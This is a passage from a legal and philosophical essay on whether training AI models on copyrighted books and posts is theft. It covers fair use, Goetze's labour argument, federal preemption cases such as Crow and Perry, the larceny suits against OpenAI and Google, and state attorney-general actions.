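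### What fair use does to the theft claim

If training is fair use, a legal charge of theft based on the copying almost certainly fails, because theft statutes punish only unlawful taking or control. A claim against Meta failed for a similar reason. The writers suing the company also alleged that it had stripped copyright notices from their books, which the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids when the aim is to conceal infringement. *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles* (Sookman, 2025) quotes Chhabria's second decision, of 27 June 2025, which dismissed that claim because the copying had to be treated as fair use, so there was no infringement to conceal.

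However, fair use excuses only the copying. It would not excuse a developer for shoplifting the book or breaking into a computer system to get the text.

If a developer loses on fair use, the ruling establishes only that it infringed copyright. Chhabria wrote that the usual consequence would be to pay for a licence, and that a developer would have to stop only if it were unwilling or unable to pay. The four fair use factors concern purposes and markets. They don't cover whether the copier was dishonest or meant to deprive the owner of anything, and a theft charge would depend on questions like those. Dilution, for example, could well become the argument that defeats fair use, even though the harm comes from new books that were never the author's property.

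A theft charge would also shift the burden of proof from the developer to the prosecutor, and a developer that lost on fair use could still have a claim-of-right defence to larceny. Two judges of the same court, ruling within two days of each other, disagreed about how to treat pirated books and market harm, so a developer could honestly have believed that training on lawfully bought books was permitted. It is harder to believe this of a developer that knowingly downloaded seven million pirated books to avoid the trouble of paying.

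## Whether it can be theft in a moral sense

A developer that wins on fair use may still have wronged the writers whose books it copied. Few writers who call this theft have a statute in mind, so pointing out that larceny requires an intent to deprive the owner doesn't answer them. But they should explain why they call it "theft" rather than something milder, such as "unfair".

In *AI Art is Theft* (2024), the philosopher Trystan Goetze defends the artists who protested against image generators such as Midjourney and Stable Diffusion. They protested after a picture that Jason Allen had made largely with Midjourney won a prize at the Colorado State Fair in 2022.

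### Goetze's argument from labour

Goetze first rules out the meanings of "art theft" that don't fit. One open letter had called image generation "the greatest art heist in history", which Goetze thinks is obviously false if taken literally, because no artist has lost a picture. Plagiarism, or taking credit for someone else's work, fits better but not well enough. Image generators occasionally reproduce training pictures. Users also ask for pictures in the style of living artists, as they did with the Polish artist Greg Rutkowski until he objected and Stability AI disabled the use of his name. But beginners imitate established artists too, so imitation can't be what makes all training theft.

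That leaves labour. Goetze quotes a digital artist who compared developers to people who send robots into a farmer's field to harvest the wheat without asking, then deliver it to bakers. Karl Marx also accused capitalists of taking labour, but his workers had sold theirs to an employer for too little, and the artists never sold theirs to the developers at all. The argument runs roughly like this:

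1. People own themselves, and so they own their labour, including the work of their minds.
2. An artist who mixes that labour with things nobody owns, such as ideas and techniques, owns the result.
3. Developers use those results to build their products without the artists' consent.
4. Using what someone else owns, without the consent that the use requires, is theft, even if the owner loses nothing.

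The first two premises come from Locke. Goetze sets aside the objection that it is unclear what "mixing" labour with a thing means. American copyright law rejects hard work as a basis for ownership, but that doesn't matter here because Goetze is arguing about what the law ought to protect.

The fourth premise includes the words "that the use requires" because artists constantly use one another's work and hardly ever ask. Without some such limit, nearly all art would be theft. Goetze bases this limit on shared expectations. People who post pictures online expect other artists to learn from them and generally welcome it, but until recently most had no idea that companies were collecting the pictures to train models. Goetze compares this with Facebook, where people shared news with their friends and the company used it to target advertisements. Interviews in *I Just Don't Want My Work Being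 Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), a study of queer artists, suggest that artists think this way. The artists interviewed distinguished between tracing someone's picture and drawing over a "publicly available base", and they cared about how the original artist expected people to use the work.

Goetze also argues that image generators are unjust in John Rawls's sense, because they benefit rich companies at the expense of artists who were already badly off. They do this by "suffocating the competition", and Goetze accepts that royalties would not fix it. This injustice is separate from theft, because a developer that licensed every picture it used would put just as many illustrators out of work without stealing anything. The point about inequality may well be right, but the theft charge depends on the expectations.

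### From pictures to text

Goetze concludes that the charge also applies to ChatGPT and any other system trained on creative work without permission. This seems right for novels, because a novelist mixes labour with common materials as much as a painter does, and expects other novelists to read her.

The labour argument is harder to apply to journalism, because most of a reporter's labour goes into finding facts, which nobody can own. If the argument covers only the wording, it leaves out most of the work that made the article valuable. Illustrators face this problem much less, because most of their labour is visible in the picture.

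Much training text also comes from people who weren't trying to earn a living from it, such as those who answer questions on forums or review products. They can complain that nobody asked them, but not that a chatbot has taken their livelihood. The point about the badly off, which Goetze illustrates with low-paid animators in East Asia, doesn't fit the New York Times very well either. Writers have also long put up with strangers quoting, summarising and indexing their work, so the expectations around text were looser, though they didn't obviously cover a machine that writes competing text.

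### Use against the owner's will

Someone who doubts Locke can still rest the charge on consent alone. On this view, the wrong is using a thing against its owner's will, however the owner came to have it and whether or not the owner loses anything. The artist Karla Ortiz, whom Goetze quotes, said of her pictures, "That data is my artwork, that's my life." Goetze connects this to Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody may treat another person merely as a means. An advantage of the argument is that it doesn't depend on how much any one book adds to a model.

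Some novelists now state on the copyright page that their books may not be used to train AI. *Don't train your model on my novel* finds such statements in a sizeable minority of recent books, both traditionally published and self-published. The statements probably have no legal force, but they matter more morally, because a developer that copies such a book can't argue that the author gave permission by not objecting.

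But authors' wishes don't settle every question about their books. A novelist can't forbid a hostile review or a parody, and a critic who writes one anyway hasn't stolen from her. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, answers the theft claim with a similar legal point, that search engines may lawfully crawl copyrighted pages. The essay *Copyright & AI* goes further and treats copyright as morally justified only as far as it is needed to promote progress, which rules out a right to control every use. Campaigners who think authors had rights before any statute will not accept that, but they still have to explain why training needs permission when a hostile review doesn't.

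Goetze answers that people have settled expectations about reviews but none that allow training. But expectations change. Anyone who posts an essay today knows that crawlers will probably collect it, so developers might turn theft into fair dealing just by continuing until everyone is used to it. Goetze could reply that people must accept a practice, not merely know about it, and the refusals on copyright pages are good evidence that many novelists don't accept this one.

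James McIntyre proposes a narrower basis for consent, which Bozenhard (2026) sets out and criticises in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*. A gallery can admit visitors and forbid photography, and McIntyre argues that a website's owner can likewise admit human readers and forbid crawlers. This argument doesn't require a right over every use of a work. Bozenhard objects that it protects whoever runs the site, who often isn't the artist. Meta trains its models on public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out. Novelists are in a worse position, since the people who run shadow libraries are unlikely to block crawlers on their behalf.

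Bozenhard prefers an argument about responsibility. People can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, or blame a plagiarist, but nobody can hold a model responsible because it is not a person. This is a real difference between a model and a human reader, but it is less clear that it supports the charge of theft, because people chose the training data and can be held responsible for that choice. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may be spread too thinly among the developers. That is hard to reconcile with the court records, which show that one Anthropic co-founder downloaded the pirated books and that Meta decided to train on them after a discussion that reached Mark Zuckerberg. Bozenhard also leaves open what property right could follow from the argument.

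### "Piracy is theft"

The most common objection to the theft charge is that authors still have their works. People were arguing about this decades before chatbots. In the 1980s, Britain's Federation Against Software Theft adopted the slogan "piracy is theft". The American film industry later ran an advertisement on DVDs that began "You wouldn't steal a car" and ended by equating downloads with theft.

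The words "piracy" and "theft" sway listeners before anyone has given an argument. Mulligan and Quinn (2012), in *Who Are You Calling A Pirate?*, write that to call something piracy is "to code it as violent, avaricious, and unjustified". "Thief" is as loaded. Listeners who picture a thief have already decided who is in the wrong, and they are unlikely to ask what the owner lost.

Stuart Green, a law professor at Rutgers, described theft as a zero-sum game in *When Stealing Isn't Stealing*, a 2012 opinion piece. When one caveman steals another's club, the first gains what the second loses, but someone who downloads a song usually leaves the musician with everything he had before. Green responds to the objection that the musician lost the price of the song by noting that the downloader might never have paid it, and that calling the unpaid price stolen assumes the conclusion. In a 2012 radio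 interview, Public Ethics Radio's *Stuart Green on Property Law*, he said that a thief destroys practically all of the owner's bundle of rights, while a copier takes only the owner's power to exclude the copier from the work. Green considers that a real wrong and would keep criminal law available for the worst cases, but he would call it unauthorised use, trespass, conversion or misappropriation rather than theft.

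Supporters of strong copyright had two replies. The first was that the usage is old and official. Copyhype's *The Copyright Infringement Isn't Theft Trope* (2011) lists laws that Congress named this way, including the No Electronic Theft Act of 1997, and quotes a federal judge who described the Napster music case as a dispute about "the boundary between sharing and theft". The second came from The Trichordist's *Is copyright infringement theft?* (2012), which answered Green directly and argued that property law is always evolving. That is true, and it shows that the word could come to cover copying, but not that copying is as bad as the thefts people already had in mind.

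The other reply is that theft doesn't need a missing object. Copyhype gives the example of a person who sneaks onto a bus. He takes nothing away, and the bus would have run anyway, but he has plainly done something wrong. The example is a good objection to the view that nobody is wronged unless they lose a thing. It is a weaker defence of the word "theft", because "free rider" is a more exact name for someone who rides without paying.

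Goetze agrees with Green that an artist whose picture is copied still has it, but denies that theft requires a loss. That definition would count every trespasser as a thief, including a stranger who camps in someone's garden. It leaves out the owner's loss, which is what made theft the most serious wrong against property.

Ordinary English doesn't entirely support Green's view either. People say that a plagiarist stole a paragraph, though its author still has it. Green (2002), in *Plagiarism, Norms, and the Limits of Theft Law*, found it odd that universities treat plagiarism as "theft" although it is not a crime as such, while many people feel no guilt about downloading pirated software, which can be a crime. But a plagiarist gains credit that should have gone to somebody else, whereas a developer that trains on a novel doesn't claim to have written it.

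So a writer who says "they stole my book" is speaking ordinary English, but the more loosely "stole" is used, the less the sentence proves about how serious the wrong was. Campaigners often mean the accusation literally. In 2025, Anna Funder and Julia Powles called today's AI systems the product of "an extraordinarily brazen criminal enterprise". Goetze is therefore unfair to think that critics who attack the literal meaning of "heist" must be arguing in bad faith.

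### Free riding, exploitation and lost work

The alternatives to "theft" aren't interchangeable, and one way to tell them apart is to ask what would put the matter right.

If the wrong is theft, developers can avoid it only by getting permission, but if it is free riding, payment without permission might be enough, for instance through a levy on developers that a public body shares out among authors. The Prindle Institute (2025), an ethics centre, leans towards free riding in the case of pictures, partly because one picture makes an infinitesimal difference to a model trained on libraries of them. It objects that developers use artists' pictures without paying, in a way that threatens the artists. The law article *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use* proposes a new right over AI training for copyright holders, to answer harms such as the advertising revenue that publishers lose when chatbots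 paraphrase their articles. If a new right is needed, authors don't yet have it in law, though they may deserve it.

Exploitation is about how the gains are divided. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty, 2025) describes AI companies as "extractive institutions", the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's term for arrangements that concentrate wealth and power in a few hands. It calls for collective licensing, in which one body negotiates for many authors and distributes royalties. Licensing would still be exploitative if the price were low enough, or if authors signed because they had no alternative. Copyhype similarly argues that it is strange to treat authors as the one supplier with no right to negotiate, when nobody disputes that AI companies must pay their engineers, chip makers and electricity suppliers. This is probably the campaigners'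 best argument, and it doesn't depend on the word "theft".

Unfair competition is the complaint that neither permission nor payment would cure, because the damage comes from the flood of cheap new work.

Campaigners reply that these distinctions are a luxury, and that "theft" is the right word for how it feels to lose a livelihood to a machine built from your own work. The loss is real. Hazra and colleagues cite research that found online job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT's release, relative to posts for manual jobs. Posts for image creation fell by 17% after image generators arrived. But the people who lost work are not always the people whose work the developers copied. An illustrator who never put a picture online can lose commissions to Midjourney, just like one whose whole portfolio went into the training set. A retired novelist whose books are in Books3 may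 lose nothing. If causing that loss were theft, the developers would have stolen from the first illustrator without taking or copying anything of hers.

### What the public thinks

Green's objection to the word rests partly on evidence about public opinion. Green and Kugler (2010), in *Community Perceptions of Theft Seriousness*, gave participants one set of scenarios that varied how the thief got the property and another that varied the type of property. In both sets, participants drew sharp distinctions when rating how blameworthy each thief was and how much punishment he deserved. Green and Kugler concluded that the law should not put all these offenders under a single label. Green later cited this and other studies as showing that ordinary people see a clear moral difference between file sharing and genuine theft, even when the property is worth the same.

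He thinks this matters because people obey the law mostly when they believe it is right, and they will lose respect for a criminal law that calls ordinary downloaders thieves. The evidence is weaker on AI training. A person who rates one theft as less serious than another may still think both are theft. File sharers were also mostly individuals who wanted a song, and people who didn't mind a teenager downloading music may feel differently about a company that downloads seven million books to build a product.

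In the interviews with queer artists, participants called AI training "stealing" and "theft", and also "scummy" and an "invasion of privacy". Their answers show how some of the people most affected talk about it, but not what the public thinks.

In *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Redmiles (2025) held an AI art competition with cash prizes for 432 participants who were not legal experts. Some participants generated pictures and others judged them. The researchers then asked who the author of each picture was and who should have the right to display and copy it. Participants most often chose the person who had used the model and the artists whose work had trained it, and less often chose the company that developed it.

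That is a striking result for the artists, since the law gives them no such rights in the output. But the researchers asked about authorship and ownership, not theft, and someone can believe that artists deserve a share of a picture without believing that anyone stole from them.

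## State enforcement and federal preemption

Local prosecutors bring most theft cases under state law because Congress has no general power to punish crime. Federal theft laws cover only matters with a particular federal interest, such as goods that cross state lines. Copyright, however, is mainly federal law, because the Constitution gives Congress power over it and since 1978 Congress has left the states almost no part in it. A state prosecutor who charged an AI developer with stealing text would therefore first have to show that federal copyright law does not preempt the charge.

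### How copyright left the states

Before 1978, federal copyright law mainly protected published works, and state law protected unpublished ones. States could also protect works that Congress had not covered. Sound recordings had no federal copyright until 1972, for example, so California made it a crime to copy them for sale. In *Goldstein v. California* (1973), the Supreme Court upheld convictions under that law.

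Congress ended this arrangement in the Copyright Act of 1976. Section 301(a), whose official text is in govinfo's *Preemption with respect to other laws*, covers rights "equivalent to any of the exclusive rights within the general scope of copyright". For any fixed work of a kind that copyright covers, published or not, those rights now exist only under federal law. The House committee behind the Act wanted to avoid any "vague borderline area" between state and federal protection, but courts have disagreed about where the border lies ever since.

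### A theft charge over a downloaded book

Judges apply section 301 in two steps. They ask whether the work is of a type that copyright covers, and then whether the state law protects a right equivalent to one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights. If both are true, federal law displaces the state claim.

Most courts use the extra-element test for the second step. A state claim survives only if it requires proof of something beyond copying, adapting, distributing, performing or displaying the work. That extra element must make the claim "qualitatively different from a copyright infringement claim", a phrase the Ohio Supreme Court took from a federal appeals court.

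Suppose a district attorney charges a developer with theft for downloading the Messina novel from a shadow library. The novel satisfies the first step of the preemption test because it is a literary work and the author fixed it by writing it down.

That first step also covers material that copyright doesn't protect. An archived manual from the U.S. Department of Justice quotes the House committee's explanation that states may not protect a work of a covered type even if it lacks originality or its copyright has expired. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question treat the ideas and facts inside a fixed work the same way. So a state probably couldn't make it theft to copy the facts out of a newspaper article, or to imitate a novelist's voice in print. State law therefore offers little help to people who share Brent Hecht's view that AI training was a theft of labour, because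 section 301 largely stops the states from protecting the labour that federal copyright leaves out.

At the second step, the judge compares what the prosecutor has to prove with what a copyright owner has to prove.

| What the prosecutor must show | Is it more than infringement? |
|---|---|
| The developer downloaded the novel | No, because downloading is copying |
| The owner had not agreed | No, because infringement also means copying without permission |
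| The developer knew this was wrong | Yes, but courts have held that it isn't enough |
| The developer meant to deprive the novelist of the novel | Probably, but she still has it |

If a state prosecutor argues that copying a novel is "taking" it, the theft charge amounts to infringement plus a guilty mind, and section 301 of the Copyright Act blocks it. If "taking" means depriving the owner of the novel, theft is different in kind from infringement and the charge might survive, but the prosecutor can't prove it because the owner still has the novel.

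A broader theft statute like New York's, which doesn't require an intent to deprive, doesn't help much against preemption, because the less an offence depends on the owner's loss, the more it resembles copyright infringement.

Some state charges can avoid federal preemption because they require more than copying. A charge of shoplifting a paperback concerns the paper and ink, which copyright doesn't cover. Trade-secret laws generally survive because they require a breach of confidence or another improper way of learning the secret. In *State v. Moning* (2002), the Ohio Court of Appeals let a charge stand because the defendant had got into a police database in violation of its access rules. A developer that broke through a paywall could face a similar charge for the break-in, but not for the training.

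### The Tammy Wynette tape

In April 1979 a Florida man named Robert Larry Crow sold an eight-track tape of Tammy Wynette's album *Golden Ring*. CBS owned the copyright, and Crow had paid it nothing. Florida prosecuted him for dealing in stolen property, although nobody accused him of stealing the tape itself. A jury convicted him, and the judge sentenced him to five years in prison.

In *Crow v. State* (Thompson, 1980), Crow argued that only federal law could punish what he had done. A Florida appeals court disagreed, reasoning that the state had charged him with dealing in the singers' stolen "royalty rights and/or services", not with bootlegging.

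After the state courts turned him down, Crow went to federal court, where the Eleventh Circuit, the appeals court that covers Florida, considered the substance of the charge rather than its name. In *Crow v. Wainwright*, Hill (1983) first addressed Florida's argument that the stolen rights came from private contracts between performers and record companies. Crow had never signed such a contract, so CBS couldn't have sued him for breaking one. Hill considered a hypothetical in which the recording could not be copyrighted but CBS had still promised Wynette a royalty on each tape. CBS would have had no claim against Crow in that case, so the only rights he had interfered with were CBS's exclusive rights to copy and distribute the recording.

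Hill then compared the offence with infringement and found that the elements matched, except that Florida had to prove a guilty mind. He held that this requirement "merely narrows the applicability of the statute", because the forbidden act is still the wrongful distribution of a copyrighted work. The federal criminal copyright offence also requires a guilty mind. The court declared Crow's conviction void.

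*Crow* is the closest precedent for a state charge over a shadow library, since a prosecutor would probably accuse the developer of receiving or dealing in stolen books. It is also a bigger obstacle than *Dowling*, the later decision on the bootleg Elvis records. A state legislature could get around *Dowling* by writing a clearer law, but under *Crow*, a law that plainly called copying a book without permission theft would only make the equivalence with copyright more obvious.

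### The Ohio bulletin board

In the mid-1990s Michael Perry ran a computer bulletin board in Ohio, a dial-up service where people shared software. Prosecutors in Hamilton County charged him with two counts of theft, two of unauthorised use of property and one of possessing criminal tools. The charges concerned programs belonging to Microsoft and to Clark Development, whose software ran the bulletin board. Perry pleaded no contest, admitting the facts but not guilt. The prosecutor conceded that the theft counts "would require legal gymnastics", and the trial judge convicted Perry only of unauthorised use.

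In *State v. Perry* (1998), Moyer wrote for a 4–3 majority of the Ohio Supreme Court that federal law blocked those convictions too. Uploading and downloading are copying, and posting a program where others can download it is distribution, so the state had proved only conduct that copyright law already covers. He noted that Perry could still have faced federal charges, and that Microsoft and Clark could sue him.

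In 1998 Microsoft asked the court to rule the other way, so that Ohio could punish people who copied its programs without permission. Microsoft is now a defendant in lawsuits by authors and newspapers over AI training, and the precedent it opposed would be one of its better defences if a state charged it.

The most useful part of *Perry* for the theft claim concerns a use that was not copying. Perry had run Clark's software to operate his bulletin board, and prosecutors argued that running a program is different from reproducing or distributing it. Moyer agreed, but asked what property Perry had used. There was no evidence that Perry had somebody else's disk, so it had to be the program itself. The only property in the program was the copyright, so the state's argument still depended on copyright.

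A prosecutor might try the same approach with AI by charging the training rather than the downloads. The Copyright Act doesn't list training among the owner's exclusive rights, so the charge wouldn't obviously duplicate one of them. It would still fail on Moyer's reasoning, because the prosecutor would have to name the property that the developer used. If that property is a physical book, someone has to have stolen the book. If it is the novel as a work, the novelist owns a copyright, which only federal law protects.

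Justice Lundberg Stratton, dissenting with two colleagues, would have upheld the convictions. She reasoned that commercial software nearly always comes with a licence, that Perry had broken its terms, and that breaking a licence differs from copying. The majority replied that nobody had put a licence in evidence, and that a licence binds only the people who agree to it. Her argument would be stronger against a developer that accepted a website's terms before crawling it than against one that downloaded a pirated novel, because the second developer has usually not agreed to any terms.

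Other courts have reached similar results. The Illinois Supreme Court struck down a state record-piracy provision in *People v. Williams* (2009), and internetcases' *Ohio record pirating statute preempted by Copyright Act* describes a later Ohio ruling.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Copyright Law*, a policy last updated in 2020, tells federal prosecutors that victims of copyright violations are unlikely to have any recourse to state criminal law. If a federal prosecutor turns down a copyright case, there may be nobody else who can bring it, so the policy tells prosecutors to give every criminal copyright matter careful attention.

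States still have some tools against piracy. According to the archived manual, 43 states had "true name and address" laws, which punish people who sell recordings without showing who made them. The offence is the misleading label, so these laws don't duplicate copyright. They are of little use against an AI developer, which isn't selling mislabelled recordings.

### The lawsuits that pleaded larceny

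Private plaintiffs have come closer than any prosecutor to getting a court to consider whether AI training is theft. Section 496(c) of California's Penal Code lets anyone injured by the receipt of stolen property sue for three times their losses, plus legal fees. In 2022 the California Supreme Court read the section broadly enough to cover a business dispute over diverted partnership money, which made it more attractive to plaintiffs' lawyers.

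On 28 June 2023, sixteen people identified only by their initials sued OpenAI and Microsoft in federal court in California. Clarkson Law Firm's *P.M. v. OpenAI LP* (2023) makes fifteen claims, including "larceny/receipt of stolen property" and conversion. It alleges that the companies "stole the contents of the internet", including people's posts and medical information, and moved the data to their own servers to train their models. The plaintiffs sued on behalf of internet users in general rather than authors, and relied on earlier rulings that people have a property interest in their personal information.

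The lawyers evidently saw that larceny requires an intent to deprive, and alleged that the companies meant to deprive people of the ability to use their information "in the way they chose". That is a weak version of deprivation, since people could still read, repost or delete what they had posted online.

The plaintiffs later withdrew this suit. Morgan & Morgan filed a very similar one, *A.T. v. OpenAI LP* (2023), in the same court on 5 September. The complaint alleged an "unprecedented theft of private and copyrighted information", with larceny as its eighth claim and conversion as its ninth. After amendments the case became *Cousart v. OpenAI*, and the complaint grew from 121 pages to 204.

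Judge Vince Chhabria, who a year later decided the authors' case against Meta, dismissed the consumer-privacy lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft on 24 May 2024 in a two-page order. Brittain (2024), in *OpenAI, Microsoft defeat US consumer-privacy lawsuit for now*, quotes his reasons. The complaint was so long and full of distracting material that it was "nearly impossible to determine the adequacy of the plaintiffs' legal claims", and it spent more than three pages on copyright without making a copyright claim. Chhabria told the plaintiffs they were "in a court of law, not a town hall meeting" but let them try again. Their lawyer, Ryan Clarkson, promised to do so with "precision and brevity".

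Google faced a third suit from the same group. Law360's *J. L. et al v. Alphabet Inc. et al* dates it to 11 July 2023 and quotes its allegation that Google was "secretly stealing everything ever created and shared on the internet". Google called the complaint an "anti-AI polemic" and said the plaintiffs had "only made things worse" in a later version. On 6 June 2024 Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed the suit, also with permission to amend. According to *Judge grants Google's motion to dismiss complaint of Jill Leovy*, a post on the AI lawsuit blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World, she cited Chhabria's concerns in *Cousart* and the overlap between the two cases in plaintiffs, lawyers and claims.

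The Google plaintiffs continued their case without a larceny claim. The court combined it with a case brought by visual artists, and the two groups filed a joint complaint in December 2024. That complaint, *In Re Google Generative AI Copyright Litigation* (Saveri, Butterick and colleagues, 2024), makes only two claims, direct copyright infringement against Google and vicarious infringement against its parent company, Alphabet. Jill Leovy, a journalist and one of the original plaintiffs, is among the ten people now suing, and Clarkson's firm is still among the lawyers. The complaint uses the phrase "years-long theft of data" only to describe Google's conduct, not as a legal claim.

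Neither dismissal order decided whether scraping or training meets the definition of larceny, or whether section 301 would have blocked the larceny claim. Chhabria said he could hardly assess the claims at all, and Martínez-Olguín adopted his concerns. Section 301 might have blocked the larceny claim for some kinds of data but not others. A forum post is a fixed literary work, so a claim over copying it would look much like a copyright claim. Someone's location or browsing history is harder to fit within copyright, since nobody wrote it as a work.

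A ruling for these plaintiffs would also have had less bearing on novelists' claims than it seemed to, because the suits were mostly about privacy. A court could decide that harvesting medical information is theft without deciding anything about published books.

### A civil theft claim in Texas

The closest thing to an appeals ruling on civil theft and section 301 comes from a dispute over bank software. Spear Marketing sold VaultWorks, a program that told banks how much cash each branch needed. BancorpSouth, one of its largest customers, sent screenshots of VaultWorks to ARGO while switching to ARGO's rival product. In 2012 Spear sued both companies in Texas state court, partly under the Texas Theft Liability Act, which lets victims of theft sue.

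In *Spear Marketing v. BancorpSouth Bank*, the defendants had the case moved to federal court by arguing that Spear's theft and conversion claims were really copyright claims. Spear then dropped the conversion claim, deleted its references to copying and asked to return to state court. The Fifth Circuit refused, because judges look at the complaint as it stood when the defendants moved the case (Wiener, 2015). Spear had also said that its secrets were ideas and methods, which copyright doesn't protect. According to 600 Camp's blog post *Trade secret tactics*, the court held that the technical secrets still fell within the subject matter of copyright. Section 301 therefore covered the theft claim and the part of the conversion claim that concerned intangible things.

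Spear then lost on the merits, and the trial judge ordered it to pay nearly $1 million of BancorpSouth's legal fees under state law. Spear appealed, arguing that it couldn't owe fees under a state law that federal law had displaced. The same appeals court rejected this argument in 2016 because no court had ever held that the state claim was preempted, according to Justia's *Spear Marketing v. BancorpSouth Bank* (2016). The two rulings are hard to reconcile, but the best explanation is probably that the claim Spear lost on the merits was the rewritten one, which no longer alleged copying.

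If an author brought a civil theft claim in Texas, the developer could move the case to federal court by arguing that the claim was really one for copyright infringement, and the author might still have to pay the developer's legal fees.

### Other state claims against AI companies

Larceny is only one of the state-law claims that plaintiffs have attached to AI lawsuits. Most of the others have failed.

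Sarah Silverman and a group of novelists sued OpenAI in 2023 for copyright infringement, negligence, unjust enrichment and unfair competition. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), Judge Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed the negligence claim because OpenAI had no legal duty to protect the authors' books. She dismissed the unjust enrichment claim because the authors had not alleged that OpenAI benefited through mistake, fraud, coercion or request. But she let part of the unfair competition claim proceed, since using books without permission to train a commercial product might be an "unfair" practice under California's broad law.

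No state-law claim got further in the case, and this one lasted less than six months. OpenAI had not raised preemption, but the judge noted in a footnote that it might be a problem. On 30 July 2024 she dismissed the claim as preempted, without permission to amend, according to the law firm Akin's summary, *Unfair Competition Claims Dismissed from OpenAI Copyright Case* (2024). That left only the claim for direct copyright infringement.

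Two weeks later Judge William Orrick dismissed unjust enrichment claims in *Andersen v. Stability AI*, the artists' case over image generators, because they too overlapped with copyright. In New York, Judge Stein dismissed the newspapers' state-law misappropriation claims in April 2025, and Ziff Davis's state-law claim against OpenAI failed as well. Some plaintiffs now drop their state claims without contesting the issue. Davila's (2025) one-page order in *Millette v. OpenAI* records that David Millette and Ruslana Petryazhna agreed to drop three state claims, leaving only copyright infringement. Documents collected by Mealey's, a legal news service, include a similar withdrawal in a case against Google.

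Soocher (2021), in *How NY Courts Find Copyright Preemption of State Law Claims*, writes that courts typically allow breach of contract claims despite preemption arguments but disagree about conversion claims. The disagreement partly reflects the facts. A claim over a physical object the defendant kept, such as a master tape, is about that object, but if the defendant only copied the work, as in nearly every author's suit against an AI developer, the claim looks like infringement.

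Judge Alsup went further in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (May 2024). X, formerly Twitter, accused Bright Data, an Israeli company that collects and sells data from public web pages, of breaking the site's terms and trespassing on its servers. X doesn't own its users' posts, and Alsup thought that letting it use state law to decide who may copy them would create a private copyright system at odds with the one Congress designed. Under this doctrine, called conflict preemption, a state claim can fail even if it passes the extra-element test.

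The main exception so far is the suit Reddit filed against Anthropic in a California state court in June 2025. Reddit alleged that Anthropic had taken users' comments to train Claude and that its crawlers had visited the site more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said they had stopped. Like X, Reddit doesn't own its users' posts, so it could not simply sue for infringement. It relied instead on its user agreement, the load on its servers, and its promises to users, such as removing posts they had deleted. Reddit's claims have survived where others failed because each concerns something other than copying, such as a broken promise or misuse of a computer. But the case is not clearly different from *Bright Data*, and a judge who shared Alsup's view could easily have treated Reddit as another platform trying to own what its users wrote.

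Reddit's approach doesn't require a court to find theft, but it would help few novelists. It depends on having terms of service and servers to defend, which a novelist whose book went from a shadow library into a training set does not have.

### Who can sue for infringement

If the wrong is infringement, only the legal or beneficial owner of an exclusive right in the work can sue under section 501(b) of the Copyright Act. The legal owner may be the author or a publisher that has bought the right. A beneficial owner is, for example, an author who has transferred the copyright in return for royalties. The owner of an American work must also generally register the copyright before suing.

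Judges apply this rule strictly. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the federal appeals court in New York held that authors' associations could not sue over their members' copyrights, because the Act doesn't let owners choose someone else to sue for them. A state attorney general is in a weaker position than the Guild because he has no members who hold copyrights. He could sue over works the state owns, such as a state university's textbooks, but not over a resident's novel.

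Congress knew how to let state attorneys general sue on behalf of their residents. It did so for price-fixing and similar violations in 1976, weeks before it finished the Copyright Act, but included no such provision in that Act.

### What state attorneys general have done instead

State attorneys general have sued AI companies, though not over training on books. On 14 October 2026, eight of them sued OpenAI in separate state courts. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) lists Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states allege that ChatGPT reinforces delusions, gives dangerous medical advice and helps users plan violence. They sued under state consumer-protection law, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI says that its protections for young users lead the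 industry and that it wants to work with states on rules for every company.

Florida, whose conviction for dealing in stolen property the federal court voided in *Crow*, had sued OpenAI in June. The Florida Attorney General's *Office of the Attorney General v. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026) also names Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a defendant. *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, a summary by the privacy organisation EPIC, describes claims of deceptive practices, public nuisance and breach of a duty of care. The part of the suit closest to training data is a request that the court stop OpenAI from collecting children's data without notice and parental consent. The Pennsylvania Attorney General joined a coalition that wrote to OpenAI after a security breach, and that letter also cites consumer-protection and data-privacy laws.

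Attorneys general have good reason to choose these laws, since they have clear authority to enforce them and recent cases have succeeded. *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026) reports that Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety before the October suits.

An attorney general could sue under consumer-protection law if a company falsely told the public that it respected publishers' opt-outs or trained only on licensed books. Deception is an extra element, and the majority in *Perry* pointed to it when distinguishing an earlier case. But the offence would be misleading consumers, so a company that openly trained on pirated books would not have committed it. A claim that the training itself was "unfair" would probably fail, as it did in *Tremblay*.

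No state appears to have charged a developer with theft over training, or to have introduced a bill that defines training as theft. The closest proposal is California's AB 412, which would require developers to identify and disclose the copyrighted works they train on. Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, argues in *California's AB 412 Still Demands Developers Do The Impossible* that developers could not practically comply. That concern is fair for a dataset scraped from millions of web pages, because nobody has a reliable list of who owns what, but less so for a folder of identifiable books. A duty to disclose differs from a right to stop copying, so section 301 preemption is less of a threat to AB 412 than to a theft bill.

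Congress could give the states more enforcement power by amending section 301. Giella (2026), in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*, reports that the Congress that meets in January 2027 may take up AI and copyright, with fair use still unsettled. Unless Congress changes section 301, states would have to leave cases that punish the copying itself to federal prosecutors.

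## Federal criminal enforcement

Federal prosecutors can charge copying as criminal copyright infringement, which covers much of what larceny misses because they don't have to show that the owner lost anything. But they must prove that the infringer knew the copying was illegal, and that would be the hardest part of any case against an AI developer.

### What the offence requires

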